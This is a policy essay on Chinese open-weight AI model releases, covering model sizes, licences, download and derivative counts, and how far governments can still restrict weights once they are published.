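# Open-weight AI releases from China and the limits they place on later restraint

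## What are open weights, and which Chinese models are published this way?

An AI model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, from startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to large firms such as Alibaba and Tencent (*Beyond DeepSeek*). People worldwide copy these models, alter them and build products on them.

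Governments face the questions of whether a state that has allowed open-weight releases can still enforce limits on AI capability later, and whether Beijing has shown that it is willing to restrict releases on security grounds. Both depend on what exactly a developer hands over when it publishes weights, and on how many of China's best models are released this way.

### What the holder of a weights file can do

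A large language model is a long calculation. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the predictions are good. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. After training, the developer saves the weights to a file.

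Practically everything the model has learned sits in that file. The program that runs the calculation is generic, and several good ones are free.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model with no connection to its developer. According to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), the Russian cloud company MWS Cloud sells access to a DeepSeek model from its own infrastructure in Russia, at 112.24 roubles per million input tokens. Customers' requests do not have to pass through DeepSeek, so DeepSeek cannot inspect them or cut them off.

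Running a model independently of its developer still costs money. A model as big as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro needs very powerful hardware, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a routing component sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, a layer has 512 routed sub-networks, and each token goes through ten of them plus one that all tokens share. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the operator needs, while the number active for each token determines how much computation that token requires.

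Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, reduces the memory it needs by storing each number with fewer bits, at some loss of accuracy. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would fill 568 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A programmer who goes by antirez offers compressed versions of about 81 and 91 gigabytes, or between two and three bits per parameter. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes these files and points to a byte-for-byte copy that 42ailab keeps on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, for users in mainland China. DeepSeek did not have to do anything for the model to be compressed or the files to be copied.

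Anyone who holds the weights can also change how the model behaves. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it costs a small fraction of the original training because the model already has its general abilities. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, while someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing requests it was trained to refuse. A derivative model is any model made from another model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, compression or merging (combining the weights of two or more models into one). Its maker can publish it for others to build on.

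Distillation, which people often confuse with these techniques, means training one model on the outputs of another. Anyone who can put enough questions to a model can do this, even if the developer never published its weights. The new model picks up some of the old one's behaviour without containing a copy of its parameters. The provider of a hosted model can watch for bulk querying and block the account, but a developer that has published its weights cannot see the querying.

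### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A closed model stays on its provider's machines. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and get replies. The provider can log a request, refuse it, suspend a customer or withdraw the model altogether. DeepSeek used this kind of control over its own hosted service when it announced that, from 14 September 2026, its servers would send every request for V4-Pro, until then its flagship, to the newer V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). API customers had to accept the switch, but anyone running a downloaded copy of a V4 model could keep using it.

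Most Chinese models are both open-weight and hosted. Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and also sells access to the model.

"Open source" is a looser term, and much of the press uses it for any model with public weights. In ordinary software, source code is the readable text from which programmers build a program, while a weights file is more like the finished program. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many people argue a truly open-source model would include its training data and training code, which few developers share. Someone with only the weights can adapt a model but cannot retrace how its developer made it or check what data it was trained on.

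Chinese usage does not distinguish open weights from open source. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, from an Australian security think tank, traces the official slogan "open source and openness" back to 2017 and finds state media applying it to cloud computing, data sets and chip architecture as well as to models. A pledge from Beijing to support open source therefore does not commit it to publishing the weights of any particular model, least of all the best ones.

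Most published weights come with a licence. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use, modification and redistribution. Chinese developers moved towards them in 2025. Alibaba had limited the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to research, for instance, whereas it put Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Some of the largest models of 2026 go back to custom terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro has two conditions, which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* sets out:

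- A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

These conditions protect Moonshot's income and brand. They are only legal obligations, so the file runs just as well for someone who ignores them.

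### Three places to put a limit

Governments can try to restrain AI at different stages, and people arguing about open weights often misunderstand each other because they have different stages in mind.

- A **development limit** is a rule on what models anyone may train at all. A ban on training runs above a set amount of computation would be one. Regulators usually count that computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that make up a training run.
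- A **release limit** is a rule on which trained models may have their weights published or sent abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed one in October 2026. As the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson describe the draft, it would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, and it could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials deem "world-leading".
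- A **use limit** is a rule on what people may do with a model that exists. Laws against breaking into computers work this way when the intruder uses AI. Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

A rule against sending weights abroad limits only a model's release. The developer could still train the model, run it inside China, and use it to help develop a stronger successor. Such a rule can keep a capability out of foreign hands, at least for a time, without slowing its growth at home.

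Chip controls are harder to classify. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models. The restrictions affected the development stage by making large training runs harder, even though they did not regulate models themselves.

A company that keeps its own model closed has made a business decision, which counts as a limit only if a government ordered or pressured the company to do it. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a government was involved, which makes the Chinese record harder to interpret.

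### Which flagships are public

The table shows six of the main model families as of late November 2026. "Active" is the number of parameters used to process each token.

| Family | Developer | Latest flagship | Total size (active) | Licence | Flagship weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | None; hosted only | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (8 billion for input, 16 billion for output) | MIT | Yes |
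| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own | Yes |
| GLM | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | — | — | Yes |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Hy4 | 770 billion (49 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Doubao | ByteDance | Doubao | — | None; hosted only | No |

In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues listed the startup MiniMax among the companies pursuing open models. The phone maker Xiaomi has also published weights from its MiMo family.

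Tencent has gone furthest in publishing its models. When it released Hy4 on 20 November, every version of its current language-model series became available for download, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*). Baidu's chief executive had long argued for proprietary models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. ByteDance publishes some models but keeps Doubao and its leading image and video generators closed.

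V4.1-Flash, in the DeepSeek row, is the smallest model of a new generation. It has the top spot because DeepSeek retired V4-Pro before the larger V4.1-Pro was ready. On 8 November, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a user-posted article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, described V4.1-Pro as in limited testing, with no confirmed launch date. How DeepSeek handles that model's weights will be better evidence of its policy than anything it has done with Flash. DeepSeek has kept publishing weights so far. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists a public weight update dated 17 October alongside the September original.

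Several developers sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October and posted the weights on 4 November. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November, promised the weights "in the coming days", and released them sixteen days later. During such a gap, no outsider has a copy of the weights (barring theft), so the developer or a government can still decide against publication. DeepSeek left almost no gap with V4.1-Flash, releasing the weights and the announcement together.

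### The case of Qwen

Alibaba has mostly kept its best models closed, even though its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, as Bloomberg reported in November 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* describes two lines that go back to the early days of Qwen, a set of open-weight models and a larger closed model usually named Max. In 2024 Alibaba offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through its chat service and API. It did the same with Qwen2.5-Max in 2025 and presented the smaller Qwen2.5-72B as the open counterpart. Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, was also closed when it came out in September 2025, and Qwen3.7 was proprietary as well.

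The exception came in August 2026, when Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. It was the first Max-class model with public weights, as The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* noted before the release. The files are on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, under a licence that Qwen wrote for this model.

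Three months later, on 16 November, Alibaba returned to its old practice and launched Qwen4-Max without weights, through its API and its own apps. It said smaller open-weight Qwen4 models would follow soon, but, as TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* notes, it gave no names, sizes, licence or date. The open-weight Qwen models include the smaller members of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Qwen3.8-Max and the lighter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The closed ones are Qwen3.7, Qwen4-Max and every Max model before 3.8.

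Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed November release with earlier Qwen flagships. That contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max, but it holds for earlier generations only if "flagship" means the largest open model. Alibaba normally keeps its Max models closed, and the open release of Qwen3.8-Max in August was an exception. Ding and Anderson, in a report mainly about Chinese models with reduced cyberattack abilities, mention the missing weights alongside the export draft that the Ministry of Commerce had issued a month before. The timing fits government pressure and Alibaba's usual commercial practice about equally well, so the decision on its own is weak evidence that Beijing restrained anyone.

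Alibaba's decision to keep the Qwen4-Max weights private also made less difference to what the public can download than the headlines suggest, because Moonshot had put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face twelve days earlier. In Alibaba's own launch charts, which no outside tester has confirmed, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Kimi 75.5 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a system works on its own at the command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi 67.2.

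## How widely have Chinese open models been copied and modified?

A developer that publishes weights cannot tell how many copies exist, because anyone with the file can pass it on. Researchers estimate the spread from the records of hosting sites, mainly Hugging Face. In those records, Chinese models are ahead of American ones from 2025 onwards, though the size of the lead depends on what the researchers count. The records also show that people modify Qwen far more often than any other model family.

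### Downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) contains the most careful count. The team, from MIT, Hugging Face and several other institutions, used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Raw logs exaggerate use because much of the traffic is automated. For instance, the program vLLM downloads an old model called OPT-125M during testing, though hardly anyone uses that model. The researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day, left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, and ignored downloads of models more than a year old in their main rankings. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers for 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen made up about 14 of China's 17 percentage points.

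Most of the remaining downloads are not attributed to any country. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% and international or online groups 23.8%, and some of these uploaders repackage other people's models. One such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen together. The ranking counts downloads under the account that uploaded the file, so when one of these accounts uploads a compressed version of Qwen or Llama (Meta's open-weight family), its downloads don't count toward China or the United States. Both countries' models have probably spread further than their percentages suggest.

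Hugging Face (2026) later reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that year ran from February 2025 to February 2026, and American models had 36.5%. Most of the difference between 41% and the earlier 17.1% seems to come from whether the total includes uploads without a country, so China's share probably didn't rise nearly that much. Without those uploads, Longpre and colleagues' figures give Chinese models 40% and American models 37%.

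*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from established developers, excluding image generators. It counted every request for a model file, apart from some odd spikes filtered from the older data. By this count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

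| Count | Downloads covered | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds created August 2024 to August 2025, including community uploads | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Alibaba accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Its Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads, while DeepSeek had 128 million in January 2026. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax get a lot of press, but their adoption in 2025 was "actually quite limited", according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

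Download counts from the summer of 2026 are larger and harder to reconcile. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, cites a Hugging Face report of about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion across all platforms. Fortune (2026) presents that figure as the total for the past six months, whereas CCPIT calls it cumulative. Even the Hugging Face figure is more than twice what Lambert and Brand had recorded for Qwen since 2023. Growth must explain part of the gap. Lambert and Brand's narrower selection of models, which omits those that search engines use to compare texts, may explain some of the rest.

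### Small models and large ones

Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, make up about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models cost little to run, and programmers build them into automated tests that download them repeatedly. By 23 May 2026 a single 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 206.8 million downloads, surely more than its number of users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters took 83% of all-time downloads on the whole platform.

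A government worried about dangerous capabilities should care more about the largest models, which have been downloaded less often but still widely. By the same date in May, DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million. Even if 99 in every 100 Kimi downloads were automated, repeated or abandoned, more than 100,000 copies would remain. Few people who downloaded it own the hardware to run it, but storing it takes only disk space, and one surviving copy is enough to make more.

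### Derivatives

Hugging Face hosted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives by the end of 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong's counts for individual models include fine-tunes, fine-tunes of fine-tunes, merges, quantised copies, and adapters, which are small files of extra trained parameters added to the original weights. In these counts, a model retrained for medical questions counts the same as one that has only been compressed.

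By August 2026 Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. That was 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models had, and Google's had 82,506. Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, it would have had 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of January, which fits Luong's figure well. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, which may include models on other hosting sites or models that Hugging Face does not link to Qwen.

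Lambert and Brand use a stricter test, counting only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluding files that just repackage a model for use on a home computer. Qwen was still the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, while Llama was the base for 11%. Such compressed copies alone therefore do not explain Qwen's lead.

Some derivatives become more popular than the models they were built from. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video captioner that ByteDance had fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Others derive from more than one model. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate R1's reasoning, so its weights derive from Qwen and much of its behaviour from DeepSeek's R1.

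### What the counts miss

Automated traffic inflates Hugging Face's download figures, but they also omit some copies. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers without contacting Hugging Face again. Cloud providers keep their own copies too. Downloads from China's ModelScope are not counted either.

Derivatives are even harder to count. Lambert and Brand find them through a tag in which the uploader names the base model. If the uploader omits the tag, through carelessness or to hide where the model came from, the derivative isn't counted. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record details such as ancestry for 2,875 of the most downloaded models, because Hugging Face's own data often lacked them. The gaps are probably worse among obscure models. A firm that fine-tunes Qwen on confidential documents also has no reason to upload the result. Spam, on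 the other hand, inflates the count. Lambert and Brand attribute a spike in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter.

Lambert and Brand argue that the ranking holds despite these problems, since the other usage data they examined show the same trend. That is a reasonable defense of the ranking, but the ranking does not measure how many working copies or private derivatives exist, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of either.

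### From Qwen to Singapore's national model

Outsiders can trace the lineage of Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). It is one of two language models in a S$70 million national programme, according to Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. AI Singapore, a programme launched by the state's National Research Foundation, develops it.

One version starts from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens and released in 2025. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* describes how AI Singapore continued the training on English and Southeast Asian text, then trained the model on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs. The English and Southeast Asian text came to about 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of what Alibaba had used. TechNode (2025) reports that Alibaba's cloud division gave technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional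 data and ran the evaluation.

AI Singapore then put the finished model online for anyone to download. Alibaba Cloud notes that there are also 4-bit and 8-bit versions for companies that want to run it on their own machines. Commercial hosts have picked it up, and Featherless AI's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* offers it in an 8-bit format. The chain now has at least five kinds of holder:

| Holder | What it holds | Who has authority over it |
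|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | The original Qwen3-32B | China |
| AI Singapore | The Singapore model, and the base it started from | Singapore |
| Hugging Face | Public copies of both | United States |
| Featherless AI and other hosts | Copies that they run for customers | The states where the host has its business and its servers |
| Anyone who has downloaded the files | A full or compressed copy | That person's own state |

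China's authority over Alibaba covers the company's technical support and next base model, but does not reach AI Singapore or later holders of the model unless they have business in China. Responsibility for safety also passes to later users. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT (Instruct model)* warns that the developers have not aligned the model for safety, and tells users to do their own safety fine-tuning.

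### Use in production, and dependence

A download isn't evidence that a business relies on the model, and even a business that does may be able to switch to something else within weeks.

Companies outside China use these models in their products. Luong reports that Airbnb's customer-service chatbots use Qwen because it is cheap and about as capable as leading American models. MWS Cloud's DeepSeek service in Russia is another example. It is unclear how common such use is. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese base models, but Luong calls the figure rough, and it is one investor's estimate, not a survey result. Luong also notes that products built on open and closed models can look much alike, and that web-traffic data miss many systems companies run internally.

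Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, come closer to measuring use. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens OpenRouter customers processed with open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Their data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they can understate the share of a developer whose usage is spread over many models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its users and models are a limited selection and its figures overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere.

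The same data suggest that OpenRouter's customers are not tied to any particular supplier. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January 2026 it had 27.2% of open-model tokens. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025. Customers who switch this quickly depend on having some good, cheap model, and most of those are currently Chinese.

Singapore has also used both American and Chinese models. TechNode describes the national programme as moving SEA-LION from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen, but AI Singapore also built a SEA-LION v4 on Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, as Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* explains. A newer version returned to Qwen, and AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026) names Qwen3.6-27B as its base.

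Malaysia is a weaker example of government use. In 2025 it launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day amid American pressure. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) uses the case to warn that governments which adopt Chinese weights may end up with Chinese chips and cloud services too.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that widespread adoption already creates "structural dependencies" that give the Chinese Communist Party leverage. Sharma thinks the dependence is still shallow, since a ministry can retrain on an American model within months. The cases above fit Sharma's view better, but they include only customers and programmes that left a public record. A bank that has spent two years building its systems around Qwen might find it much harder to switch. Sharma expects dependence to deepen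 if fine-tuned models, software tools and trained engineers build up around Chinese models faster than users can move.

According to Sharma, foreign users depend on the next release. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore would still have a working model, but that model would fall behind unless AI Singapore found another supplier for its next base model.

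## What can a government still control after weights are public?

A government that regrets a release can still give orders to people and companies within its jurisdiction, and it can try to control the hardware that large models need.

If Beijing ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, anyone who had already downloaded the model could still keep a copy. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July 2026 (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A model that large is hard to run, but its files download in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection and fit on a two-terabyte drive.

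### Moonshot deletes its files

Moonshot is a Chinese company, so it would have to obey. It would take the files off its own servers and delete its pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope. Beijing wouldn't need help from Hugging Face, an American company, for this step, because account holders can delete their own uploads. Software that fetches K3 from Moonshot's page would stop working until someone pointed it at another source, but copies that others had already made would remain.

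In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face. K3 has been public for months, so people have had much longer to download it.

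### Hosting sites take down the other copies

Beijing would then have to deal with copies that other people had uploaded. Alibaba runs ModelScope, so Chinese authorities could order the company to remove every version of K3 from the site, and users in mainland China would lose a convenient source. Hugging Face has no duty to obey such an order. It would remove copies only if American law required it, if Moonshot made a valid legal complaint, or if it chose to.

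Hugging Face has sometimes chosen to remove models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a co-founder of the company took down one model of Xi Jinping's voice, citing rules against impersonation without consent, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Hugging Face might therefore agree to a government's nonbinding request to remove a model, but the government couldn't count on it.

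Even Washington might struggle to compel the company. Cheung and Wang argue that the United States has no legal means of controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. If Washington and Beijing both wanted K3 taken down, American officials would probably need a new legal basis or the company's goodwill.

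Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) says the site hosts more than 3 million models and promises that it will keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since people who download models need chips to run them. But it also needs US government permission to export its best chips, which might make it more willing than an independent Hugging Face to do the government a favour. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. In early December, Nvidia still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes'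 *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA helps show how much a cooperative host could achieve. In February of that year, Meta released the model only to approved researchers. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote in a letter (US Senate, 2023) that the full model appeared on BitTorrent within days. People who download a file through BitTorrent also share pieces of it with one another, so no central server holds the file and no single company can remove it.

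Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta sent takedown requests. Meta's (2023) copyright notice to GitHub named a single repository, llama-dl, and alleged that most of the copies made from it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, so one complaint can clear hundreds of copies from a site. The notice did not remove copies shared over BitTorrent, and in June the senators still described LLaMA as available to anyone in the world.

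GitHub could act so broadly because its records linked the copies to their parent. People who expect a takedown can avoid leaving such links. In 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that recreate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website gave visitors a link to the new copy when they entered a deleted model's name, old address or hash.

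A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a host can use them to find exact copies, as the archivists did. But any change to the file changes the hash, so a host that searched for K3 this way would miss every fine-tuned or compressed version. It could instead look for K3's unusual structure and enormous size, which would work better for a model this big than for the small files that Civitai users were hiding.

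We can't tell from the Civitai numbers how many models survived, because the 5,000 are only the ones a journalist could find, and others may be on private drives. Some obscure models may have disappeared because nobody saved them, but K3 is too well known for that to happen.

Many backups also depend on Hugging Face. An account there named "backups" holds a copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with 685 billion parameters, and its owner asks the site not to delete the account. Such a copy is useful if DeepSeek removes the original, but not if Hugging Face removes every copy of the model from its site.

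### Moonshot changes the licence

A developer can offer different licence terms to people who download a model later, but withdrawing permission from those who already have it is harder. Tencent chose the Apache 2.0 licence for Hy4, which is expressly irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms, so existing users would keep their rights even if Tencent stopped offering the model.

Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3 and kept more control. As with K3.1 Pro, large companies that offer the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the clause Willison quotes extends this requirement to commercial use of derivatives. Beijing could order Moonshot to refuse new agreements and end existing ones where their terms allow. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have also had to register with the authorities before licensing listed technology abroad, according to ChinaTalk's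 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Enforcing its licence against large hosts is probably the most useful control Moonshot has left outside China. These hosts have lawyers, assets and reputations, and an American court might enforce the licence against an American company even though Beijing has no authority there. Moonshot would have to bring the case, though, and the strength of its claim is unclear because courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, which are numbers that a program adjusted automatically. Still, GitHub acted on Meta's notice in 2023 without waiting for a court ruling.

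The clause does not cover hosts with less revenue or people who run K3 for themselves. DeepSeek kept even less control over V4.1-Flash by choosing the MIT licence.

### Cloud companies stop serving the model

On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Beijing could stop Alibaba and other Chinese cloud companies from serving K3 at home, and could put heavy pressure on their data centres abroad.

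It could not give the same order to Amazon. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions that Z.ai's models are available on Amazon Web Services, which operates under American law. MWS Cloud, the Russian company that sells access to DeepSeek, is under Russian jurisdiction. Other copies run outside public clouds. Dell, for instance, lists Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on a portal for customers who run models on their own Dell servers.

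SiliconANGLE (2026) described reports in July that the Trump administration might ban US companies from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would remove a large part of the commercial supply of K3, but hosts in Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia could keep offering the model unless their own governments also banned it.

### Users in China may no longer run it

The last order would go to users. Chinese law covers individuals and companies in China, and big companies would mostly comply, because employees and inspectors can report them. Enforcing the order against someone with a private machine would be much harder, because anyone who already has the files can run K3 offline, where no provider or regulator would see it.

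Beijing would also have to decide whether its own institutions could keep using K3. Cheung and Wang explain that government bodies, banks and the armed forces value open weights because they can run a model offline on confidential data. A complete ban would deny them K3, while an exemption would leave working copies across these institutions.

A ban would be more effective against people who use K3 in public. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese platforms verify identities and monitor what people post. Someone who used a private copy of K3 to reach a large audience in China would probably leave a trail. The police might catch that person through the messages without knowing which model had written them.

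By now the order would have removed K3 from the places where it is easiest to get and made the model riskier for Chinese companies, and perhaps for large foreign hosts. This would matter to an ordinary business, which could easily switch to another model, but much less to a hacking group with a copy on a drive. A government issuing a security order would presumably have users like the hacking group in mind.

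Beijing has not proposed such a recall. In October 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the ministry's proposed export controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The exemption may be meant to reassure developers, but it also spares the ministry from having to enforce a rule against copies it can't reach.

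### How a closed model differs

The United States gave a similar order for two closed models in June 2026, and it worked within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

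Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. It had to cut off Americans too because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic, an interested party, disputed the reasons for the order. The letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Whether the order was wise doesn't affect how well it worked, because both models still ran only on machines that Anthropic controlled or could cut off.

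Because the models were closed, the government could also relax the order later. By early July it had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, while Mythos was available only to some trusted American organisations.

Moonshot could likewise withdraw and restore K3 on its own servers, but it could not withdraw a copy that someone in Jakarta had downloaded. If it trained a safer version, people who had the old one could keep using it.

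Closed models stay controllable only as long as nobody outside gets the weights. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved, but once one of those copies was on BitTorrent, Meta had little more control over the model than if it had published the weights on purpose. If someone stole the weights of Mythos and posted them online, Anthropic and the US government would be in the same position.

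### What hardware does a copy need?

Someone who holds the weights still needs a machine that can run them. Large models normally run on accelerators, chips that do the multiplications of a neural network very quickly and have their own fast memory, in many cases 80 gigabytes per chip.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it to work at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, so the parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes. An operator needs at least 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. The published files are 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format stores extra scaling numbers, and would need 20 accelerators. The operator also needs memory for the text that the model is working on.

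The same calculation gives very different results for other models:

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3, compressed further | 2.8 trillion | 2.5 | 875 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, if stored at 4 bits | 552 billion | 4 | 276 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, if stored at 4 bits | 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | 1 |

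A good graphics card for video games has enough memory to run the last of these. A government could not realistically use hardware restrictions to stop people from running a model that size, because such cards are already in millions of homes.

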